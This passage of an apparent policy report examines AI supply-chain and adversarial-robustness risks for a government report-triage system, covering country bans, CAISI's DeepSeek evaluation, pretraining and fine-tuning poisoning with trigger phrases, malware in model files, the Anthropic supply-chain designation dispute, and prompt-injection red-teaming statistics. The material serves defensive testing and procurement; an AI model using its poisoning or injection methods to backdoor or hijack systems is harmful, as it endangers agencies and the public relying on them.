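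Excluding suppliers by name lets a government act on evidence about one supplier without restricting the others. But a supplier can get around the exclusion by setting up a subsidiary, or someone else can republish its model weights under a new name.

Inspection applies the same test to every model, wherever it came from. It costs more, and it can reveal faults but cannot prove that a model has none. The last option is to accept a model with limits, on the assumption that inspection has missed something. The buyer restricts the tools connected to the model, has people check its work and keeps an older version in reserve. These measures help less when the wrong answer itself does the harm, as when the triage model gives an urgent report low priority.

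### Exclusion by law

Section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from its parent High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for military activities such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence.

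The ban also applies to contractors, as the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) points out. Another firm, Freshfields, says it covers the use of such AI while performing defence or intelligence contracts, and compares it with the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment. The definition includes anyone High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and companies under unmitigated ownership, control or influence from one of the four countries. It also includes companies on certain lists, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. A contractor therefore has to check who owns a developer as well as where it is based.

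Chinese models are harder to exclude than Huawei routers, which an inspector can find and unplug, because other companies can build new models from them. If an American start-up fine-tuned a Chinese open-weight model and sold it under its own brand, a contractor might argue that the start-up had developed it. A cautious contractor would treat it as banned, because most of the original weights, and possibly any backdoor in them, would remain. It is harder to decide whether a ban covers a model that was only trained on a Chinese model's answers.

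The ban also treats DeepSeek's app and a copy of DeepSeek's weights on the contractor's isolated server alike, although their risks differ. The app sends whatever the user types to servers in China. The isolated copy sends no data out, so the remaining risks are a backdoor, a malicious file and poor resistance to manipulation, and an inspector can test for the last two.

Section 6604 is narrower. It instructs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek "or its successors" from intelligence agencies' systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* gives the deadline for the first guidelines as 60 days after enactment, or 16 February 2026. The section would still apply if DeepSeek were renamed, but it doesn't cover any other Chinese developer. Neither section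 binds civilian agencies, so a contractor could be barred from selling the Pentagon a triage system built on an Alibaba model and still offer it to a civilian office.

### What the DeepSeek evaluation measured

The US government has both banned and tested DeepSeek's models. In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models at NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reports that CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

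| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | The same model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Software and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
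| Politically sensitive questions | DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers |

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) gives the figures on hijacking and politics, CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* gives those on jailbreaking, and NIST's summary gives those on tasks and cost.

The first row matters most for the triage system because it covers agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, and hidden text in a report is an example of this. The 94% figure is more striking but less relevant, because users don't ask the triage model how to commit crimes.

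A ratio also does not show how safe either model is. If a US model obeyed 1% of hidden instructions (an invented figure), a model 12 times as likely to obey them would obey 12%. Someone who sent in ten independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and about a 72% chance against the second. The better model is worth having, but an agency that relied on it alone would still lose some reports.

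The evaluation is open to criticism because the evaluator has an interest in the result. NIST describes CAISI as a key element in its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, as announcing that "American AI dominates". The numbers may still be right, and outside researchers can repeat the hijacking tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The political questions belong in a separate assessment, since a biased answer about Taiwan is not a security flaw in a tool that sorts reports.

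More seriously, the results do not support a ban by country. They cover only one developer, and a model's vulnerability to hijacking is not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. Taken alone, the results would support refusing any model that does badly on the hijacking test, including an American one. The argument for excluding all AI from four countries has to depend on what their governments could make a company do.

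Test results also go out of date. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 and estimated the gap between leading American and Chinese models at roughly eight months, according to NIST. NIST also reports that CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, and agreed to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through USAi, a federal platform. Shared testing could suit small agencies well, because one group of specialists could test a model for many buyers, but the triage contractor's fine-tuned version would still need its own test.

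### How few poisoned documents it takes

Inspecting training data is harder than people once thought. Earlier researchers studying how to poison a language model's pretraining, its first and largest stage of training, assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.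 If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the tokens, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

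Souly and colleagues deliberately tested a simple behaviour. Gibberish is easy to measure and would embarrass a developer more than it would harm anyone. They got similar results with a model that switched from English to German, but they leave open whether a subtler backdoor needs more examples. The largest model they tested was small by today's standards, and the backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive post-training, in which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Other researchers have seen backdoors survive in larger models, but they planted those backdoors later in training. The developer of the triage system's base model may therefore have removed a crude backdoor without knowing it was there, but the agency can't count on that.

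#### The 50,000 records

The agency's records enter the system at a different stage, fine-tuning, so the figure of 250 may not apply. But Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Doubling the agency's 50,000 clean records would therefore do little to weaken an attack. The number of poisoned records needed will depend on the behaviour and the training method, and nobody has measured it for this system.

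The experiment differs from this case more in what the attacker controls than in the numbers. In the experiment, the researchers wrote both the trigger and the wrong answer paired with it. An outsider who plants a trigger code in harmless reports doesn't choose the labels, because officials assign them, so the model can learn only that the code goes with routine reports. If the records have the same mix as the daily reports, 49,000 of the 50,000 are routine anyway, and the code adds very little to what the model would already predict.

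That protection disappears if the contractor balances the data, as developers often do when one category is rare. With equal numbers of urgent and routine records, a code that appears only on routine ones becomes a very good clue that a record is routine. An engineer who can edit labels is in the strongest position to attack, because they could attach the code to real emergencies and mark them routine, much as the researchers did.

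The agency should set its limits in numbers of records rather than percentages, because a rule that accepted up to 1% suspicious records would let through 500 in a data set of 50,000. It would be better to cap how many records can come from one sender and to search for unusual strings that appear many times under a single label. An official should look at any such string before training starts. The contractor should also tell the agency whether it balances the data, because few buyers would think to ask.

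### Malicious model files

Attackers have also put ordinary malware inside model files on public repositories. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. One opened a connection that let a stranger control the computer that loaded it. Some of the others may have been researchers' demonstrations, so the number of actual attacks may be lower.

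A year later another company, ReversingLabs, described two models on the same site whose files the site's scanner had not flagged. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual format and left them partly broken. The scanner could not read them properly, but Python ran the harmful commands at the start of the file before it reached the damaged part. Hugging Face removed both models soon after ReversingLabs reported them.

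Inspection works fairly well here because the danger is in code rather than the learned numbers. The triage contractor can use a format that stores only numbers, compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one on the developer's page, and open the file first on a machine with no network connection. A ban by country would have helped little in either case, since anyone can open an account and upload a model under a reassuring name.

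### What a bill of materials lists

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. Software companies already write one for the libraries in their programs, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and data sets. A useful one for the triage system would look roughly like this.

| Part | What the contractor would list | What the entry cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
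| Base model | Developer, country, version, licence, fingerprint of the weights | A backdoor in the weights |
| Earlier models | Any model whose weights or answers the developer reused | Reuse that the developer kept quiet |
| Base model's training data | Sources and dates of collection, if known | Which pages an attacker had altered |
| Fine-tuning data | The 50,000 records, their senders and dates, who labelled them | A trigger code that nobody has noticed |
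| Software | Libraries, file formats and versions | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Tests | What the contractor tried and the results | Attacks that nobody tried |

The entry for the base model's training data will often be the least complete, because many developers publish a model's weights but not the data used to train it. Even a complete list would not help much against poisoning. If every document used to train the 13-billion-weight model had been as long as the poisoned ones, the list would have had about 155 million entries, with nothing to mark the 250 poisoned ones.

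A bill of materials, like other records of where data came from, is more useful after somebody has found a problem, because the agency can look up which of its systems used the faulty part. The agency could also use the rows on the base model and its ancestors to answer most of the questions that arise under Section 1532. But the supplier fills in the form, so the agency should check what it can, starting with the fingerprints.

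### A supplier that can still change its model

A supplier may also keep the power to change a model after the buyer depends on it. In 2026 the Pentagon treated this as a security risk in an American company, Anthropic. The company's contracts barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

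Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers. An analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law. The government told a court that the designation under one of the laws would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

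#### The two sides' arguments

The government's argument appears mainly in a memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which in his view raised the possibility that the company might disable its software. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

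Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote "kill switch", and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. It argued that Congress aimed the law at hostile states and other bad actors. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also argued that officials were punishing it for disagreeing with them.

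#### The two rulings

The courts split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California vacated the designation under the first law (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She called the government's record "slim" in the order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no "articulable basis" for believing it would sabotage its model, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk notes.

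On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. That 2018 law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product for purposes such as denying its function. The majority held that this definition doesn't require a bad motive. It also addressed the lack of a kill switch, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon can't use AI "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

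The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two laws define the risk differently and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts did disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that it had retaliated for criticism, while the appeals court found that it had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the September ruling for treating open licence terms like hostile acts. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so its members have a stake in the outcome.

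On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

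#### What a buyer can take from the case

Whichever side wins, the technical point about updates is correct, and it applies to any company that hosts and retrains a model, not only Anthropic, because retraining can change how the model behaves. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other technology companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Those agreements settle the argument over permitted uses, but the Pentagon still depends on what its suppliers put into the next version of each model.

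For security purposes, a restriction that a supplier writes into a contract differs from a change it makes to a model in secret. A buyer can read the restriction and plan for it by using another model for the forbidden task, whereas a secret change is an attack on the model. The government can fairly reply that even a written restriction is hard to plan for if the parties disagree about its meaning in the middle of an operation. Clearer terms, and a second supplier for essential work, would reduce that risk with less harm than a ban, though neither would have satisfied a department that wanted no such restrictions.

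### Accepting a supplier with limits

A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, and described by Vincent, would let the Pentagon keep using large suppliers but monitor them more closely. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to report who can access their model weights, how they protect them, and any time a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. This would give the Pentagon details it could not get by inspecting a finished model. The threshold would exclude small firms such as the triage contractor.

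The agency can set its own limits for that contractor. One advantage of open weights is that the base model's developer has no control over the copy on the contractor's server. The contractor, however, can change the model every month, so the contract should give the agency a copy of each approved version, the software needed to run it and the right to run it elsewhere. If the contractor went out of business, refused a task or delivered a bad update, officials could go back to last month's model. For sorting reports, a model that is a few months old is usually good enough. The Pentagon can less easily do this with frontier models, because suppliers rarely hand over the weights and an old version soon falls behind.

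## Testing whether a system withstands attack

An agency that pays for each new version of a model only if it passes a test must decide what counts as passing. An ordinary acceptance test feeds a system typical inputs and counts the errors. A security test also needs someone trying to cause a particular error, so the result depends on that person's skill, knowledge and patience as well as on the model.

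### Setting up the test

The agency first decides how much access the simulated attacker will have. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its answers and the probability it gave each one, and attackers who see only the answers. Someone who sends a report to the triage system sees even less, because the label goes to officials. But the base model is public, so that person could practise on a full copy of it, and a realistic test should let the tester do the same.

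The attacker's goal should be something a program can check, such as getting an urgent report labelled routine. "Mislead the system" is too vague. The agency might pick 40 urgent reports that the model labels correctly when nobody has tampered with them, so that the test doesn't count the model's normal mistakes as successful attacks.

The agency then fixes the number of attempts before the test starts, because a tester who may stop at any time can produce almost any success rate. Suppose the tester gets 50 attempts on each of the 40 reports, with these invented results:

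| Urgent reports | Attempts | Successes | Harm if officials read the report late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two about blocked roads | 100 | 16 | Low |
| One about leaked personal data | 50 | 3 | Moderate |
| One about a gas leak | 50 | 1 | Severe |
| The other 36 | 1,800 | 0 | None in this test |
| **All 40** | **2,000** | **20** | |

The tester succeeded in 1% of attempts but on 10% of the reports. Both figures are correct, but a contractor would prefer to quote the lower one. Neither figure reflects that the single success on the gas leak matters more than the 16 on blocked roads, so the agency should record the harm for each report.

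Testing also has to check that the model still does its job. A model that marked every report urgent would pass the attack test, since no attacker could get a report labelled routine, but it would be useless to the officials. The tester should therefore also run a batch of ordinary reports and confirm that the model marks about 2% of them urgent.

The contractor retrains the model every month, and the agency can't afford a full test each time. After each update, the contractor can rerun every attack that has worked before, which is cheap and shows whether an old weakness has come back. A tester who invents new attacks should examine the system before its first use, after any change to the base model, instructions or tools, and perhaps once a year otherwise. A change of tools requires a new test even if the weights stay the same, because an attack that used to make the system produce a wrong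 label might now make it send an email.

### The experiments of 2025

The models in the main experiments of 2025 are out of date, so the success rates can't be used to judge current products. The experiments are still useful because they measured how much a result changes when only the test changes.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used AgentDojo, a public framework with simulated settings such as an office and a bank. In each scenario, a user gave the agent a harmless task, and while doing it the agent came across text containing instructions to do something harmful. The best attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, then wrote new attacks for this model, developing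 them on some of the office tasks and measuring them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The new attacks also worked in settings that the red teamers had not used to develop them, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target. The institute then looked at five harmful tasks separately. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The agent often ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It stole and deleted the user's files much less often, though that would do great damage. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

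In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition to attack AI models, with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Automated judges scored the results, and experts from the British and American institutes could review appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every kind of targeted behaviour.

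About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The organisers report an average success rate of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions instead of attempts. An agency comparing two products should check that both suppliers used the same denominator. The 12.7% average also combines a 5.7% rate for attacks typed directly to the agent with a 27.1% rate for attacks hidden in outside material. The higher rate is the relevant one for a system that reads reports from the public.

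The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attempt succeeded on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers picked attacks already known to work. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break, so an agency can't rely on buying the most capable model to protect itself.

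Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, choosing the attack most likely to defeat each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the attacks were automated searches that used each failure to improve the next attempt, and more than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. For one, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate was 96%, compared with 2% in its developers' test. The most resistant of four filters still let through 71% of attacks.

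Knowing more about a defence also helped the attacker. Against one defence that relied on a secret check, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the check and 95% with full knowledge of it. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and used different tests for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences. The results also don't justify switching filters off, because filters are inexpensive and stop unsophisticated attacks. The business owner who wants a complaint ignored may never try a more sophisticated one.

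### Results on the models of 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a follow-up competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. An attack usually counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and the attacker tries to make it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The triage system could fail in almost the same way.

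Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). But they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn.

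The best published results on newer models are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Gray Swan ran two kinds of test. One used a fixed list of 1,804 attacks from its competitions. The other used an automated attacker that had trained on 40 coding scenarios and then got 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training the attacker for longer on more varied attacks.

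| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list: chance of success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Earlier automated attacker: share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Stronger automated attacker: share of attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Stronger attacker, with Anthropic's extra safeguard on | 12.80% | 18.21% |

Fable 5.1 looks almost immune on the fixed list, but the stronger attacker beat it in more than half of all attempts. Other developers' models did far worse on the fixed list, with attack success rates mostly between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. The ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 also depends on the attacker, so a buyer who had seen only the second row would have chosen Opus 5, and one who had seen only the third would have chosen Fable 5.1.

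Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's advantages unrealistic, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of a system, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice them. This objection is fair for most products but only partly applies to the triage system. Anyone can download its base model, and repeated attempts could go unnoticed among the 10,000 reports it receives from outsiders each day.

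When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the stronger attacker's successes came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have produced a nearly perfect score that didn't reflect the system customers use. The triage contractor should therefore also test whatever takes over when the main model fails or declines.

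Safeguards around a model can help more than the model's own training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced the hijacking rate for an Opus 4.8 browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's strongest safeguards reduced it from 2.64% to zero in 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. But the attackers developed those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. In the coding test, even with the extra safeguard, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

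Jailbreaks follow a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with a panel of five AI judges checking every apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did well against direct attacks but worse against those that arrived through tools or outside content.

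These figures are for versions that have already been superseded. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and an agency that switches to it needs new test results.

### From one attempt to many

A success rate for a single attempt can make a system look safer than it is, because attackers may try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the success rate against the triage system is one in 100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

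| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 365 attempts (one a day for a year) | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3.6% | 63% |

If the model is 100 times more resistant, an attacker therefore needs 100 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The extra attempts can also make the attack easier to notice. A hundred doctored reports in one day would add 1% to the agency's intake and might go unnoticed, but 10,000 would double it. An attacker could still spread the 10,000 over a year, at about 27 a day, which is one reason to limit how many reports each sender can submit.

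The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is seldom true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan benchmark, in which a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have risen to 38% after ten and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. In the 2025 hijacking tests, the average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25, whereas 25 independent attempts would have made success nearly certain.

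This is probably because some attacks nearly always work on a given task and others almost never do. In the extreme case, an attacker could always hide one urgent report in 100 and never hide the other 99. The average success rate would be 1%, but 100 attempts to hide one particular report would still have only a 1% chance of succeeding overall.

However, an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it the next day, pass it on or try it on other systems. The first success against the triage system may take a thousand attempts and the second only one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. A few skilled people can have a large effect on such results. Four participants wrote all the attacks in four of the five most widely effective groups.

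The 63% figure is a reason to be wary of small percentages, but it isn't a forecast. The agency can get a better estimate by having the tester make 100 real attempts on each report, with time to learn between attempts, and counting the reports on which at least one attempt succeeds.

### Testing image recognition in the field

Military systems that recognise vehicles or people in images are exposed mainly to evasion, and testers have to account for distance, light and camera angle as well as the model. In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme on the problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD).

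GARD's most useful products are tools for testers, which DARPA made public in 2021. The Armory platform runs the same attacks against different defences so that people can compare the results. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM had started earlier, is a library of attacks and defences. Google contributed training material, and MITRE contributed APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patterns meant to fool object detectors. The patterns often lost their effect in these settings, although some still worked. DARPA planned to hand GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in fiscal year 2024. The programme also funded research on defences, but nobody has yet produced a defence that stops evasion in general.

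Laboratory results need care because physical tests show that attacks can succeed less often outdoors. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) altered a real stop sign. The model misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The attackers had complete knowledge of the model, which only had to name a sign already cropped from the picture. Many of the same researchers later attacked a detector that also had to find the sign in the scene. It missed the altered sign in more than 85% of frames indoors, but in 72.5% or 63.5% outdoors, depending on the kind of alteration.

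An attack's success rate per frame differs from its success rate per encounter, because a car's camera captures the same sign many times as it approaches, giving the model several chances to classify it correctly. If each frame had an independent 84.8% chance of fooling the model, the chance of ten in a row doing so would be about 19%. The real figure is probably higher because neighbouring frames look much alike.

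Attackers can sometimes defeat a model without knowing how it works. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA exercise in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect Marines as they walked around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it from 300 metres away using improvised disguises and odd ways of moving, and the robot detected none of them. The exercise tested only one prototype, and eight successes out of eight are still consistent with a true success rate of about 70%. Still, it shows testers that people who have never studied machine learning may find weaknesses that specialists overlook.

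DARPA's successor programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), takes testing closer to real operations. It aims to build a permanent AI red team and exercise it repeatedly against autonomous ground and air vehicles that the military expects to field within one to three years. The team combines physical changes to the scene with attacks on the model, ordinary hacking and electronic warfare, which is sensible because an enemy would combine them too. For example, jamming a vehicle's radio link could leave it relying on a camera that the attacker already knows how to fool. The findings on real vehicles will probably be secret, so civilian agencies may be able to use SABER's methods but not its results.

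### Who may test a classified system

Classified systems cannot be tested in public competitions, because testers need a security clearance and a reason to know about the system. At the Pentagon, the armed services have their own test organisations, and the NSA certifies the red teams that attack military networks. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut that office to 46 people, about half its previous size. CAISI's main role is to lead unclassified evaluations, and the classified benchmark under the June 2026 order measures how well models can hack, not how well they resist attack.

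Few people can therefore test the systems that matter most, although the competitions suggest that a large and varied group finds more weaknesses. An agency can partly get round this by building an unclassified copy with the same base model and settings but invented records. Outsiders attack the copy, and a cleared team then tries the successful attacks on the real system. Attacks often carry over from one model to another, so this method should reveal many weaknesses, but it won't reveal those that come from the secret training data.

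The triage system is easier to test. Even if its reports contain controlled unclassified information, testers do not need a security clearance, only a lawful government purpose for seeing it. If they test the system with invented reports, they do not need to see real ones.

### What a pass means

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts on the triage system and none succeeds. If the attempts were independent, the agency could be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, because at 1% a run of 300 failures would happen only 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row. Few contracts will cover that many attempts by a skilled person, so anyone who claims such a low rate has probably relied on an automated attacker.

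Even 30,000 failed attacks are evidence only about attacks like those the tester tried. Nasr and colleagues rightly argue that an evaluation can fail to break a defence but can't prove it robust. A pass means that one version of the system, with particular tools, withstood a particular tester for a stated number of attempts. It is not evidence about later versions of the model, or about a backdoor whose trigger the tester didn't know. The poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that an attacker may need few examples to plant such a backdoor.

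Testing is still useful because without it the authorising official would have to guess at the risk. An official who knows that a skilled tester hid the report about a gas leak once in 50 attempts can decide whether to accept that risk or have officials read every report that mentions gas.

Agencies lack an agreed standard for how hard a tester should try. Experts told GAO that generative AI's cyber abilities have no accepted evaluation criteria, and they also pointed to the fast pace of change and outdated frameworks. GAO adds that such models can give different outputs for identical inputs, so repeating a test exactly may not produce the same result. These difficulties probably explain much of the gap, since a criterion that takes two years to agree would apply to models no longer in use. GAO's finding concerns what AI tools can do, but there is no more agreement on how to measure their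 resistance to attack. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public for ways to measure the security of AI agents. One of GAO's policy options is to expand AI testing environments, which would at least let agencies compare products under the same conditions.

### Signs of a weak test

The most common weakness in these tests is a fixed list of attacks, and developers can make it worse by training on the same list. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers do. On coding tasks, attackers using a fixed list had a 0.3% chance of beating Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, while a stronger automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts. A fixed list is fine for checking monthly updates, but a contractor shouldn't offer it as the main evidence that a system withstands attack.

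A tester who has no time to adapt produces much the same result as a fixed list of attacks. If the report shows two days of work and no second round after the first attacks failed, the test measured only how the system handles a rushed attacker. It is also a bad sign if the contractor hid the defences from the tester, because a real attacker may eventually learn about them.

Narrow coverage is harder to notice. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks that arrived through connectors to other services. An attack's route can greatly affect whether it succeeds. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding setting, but when the model operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. For the triage system, a test that used only typed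 text would miss instructions hidden in attached documents.

An auditor should also check who or what decided whether an attack had worked. AI judges are cheap, but attackers can fool them too, so a person should review a sample of both successes and failures. The auditor should check the test settings as well. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs on Claude models were labelled as having extended reasoning off when it was on, and Anthropic corrected the figures in its September report.

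The agency can check the tester's skill cheaply by also supplying a version of the system with its defences removed. If the tester can't break that version either, their failure to break the real system mostly reflects a lack of skill, and the agency should hire another tester before paying for the model.

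## Reporting attacks and sharing what is learned

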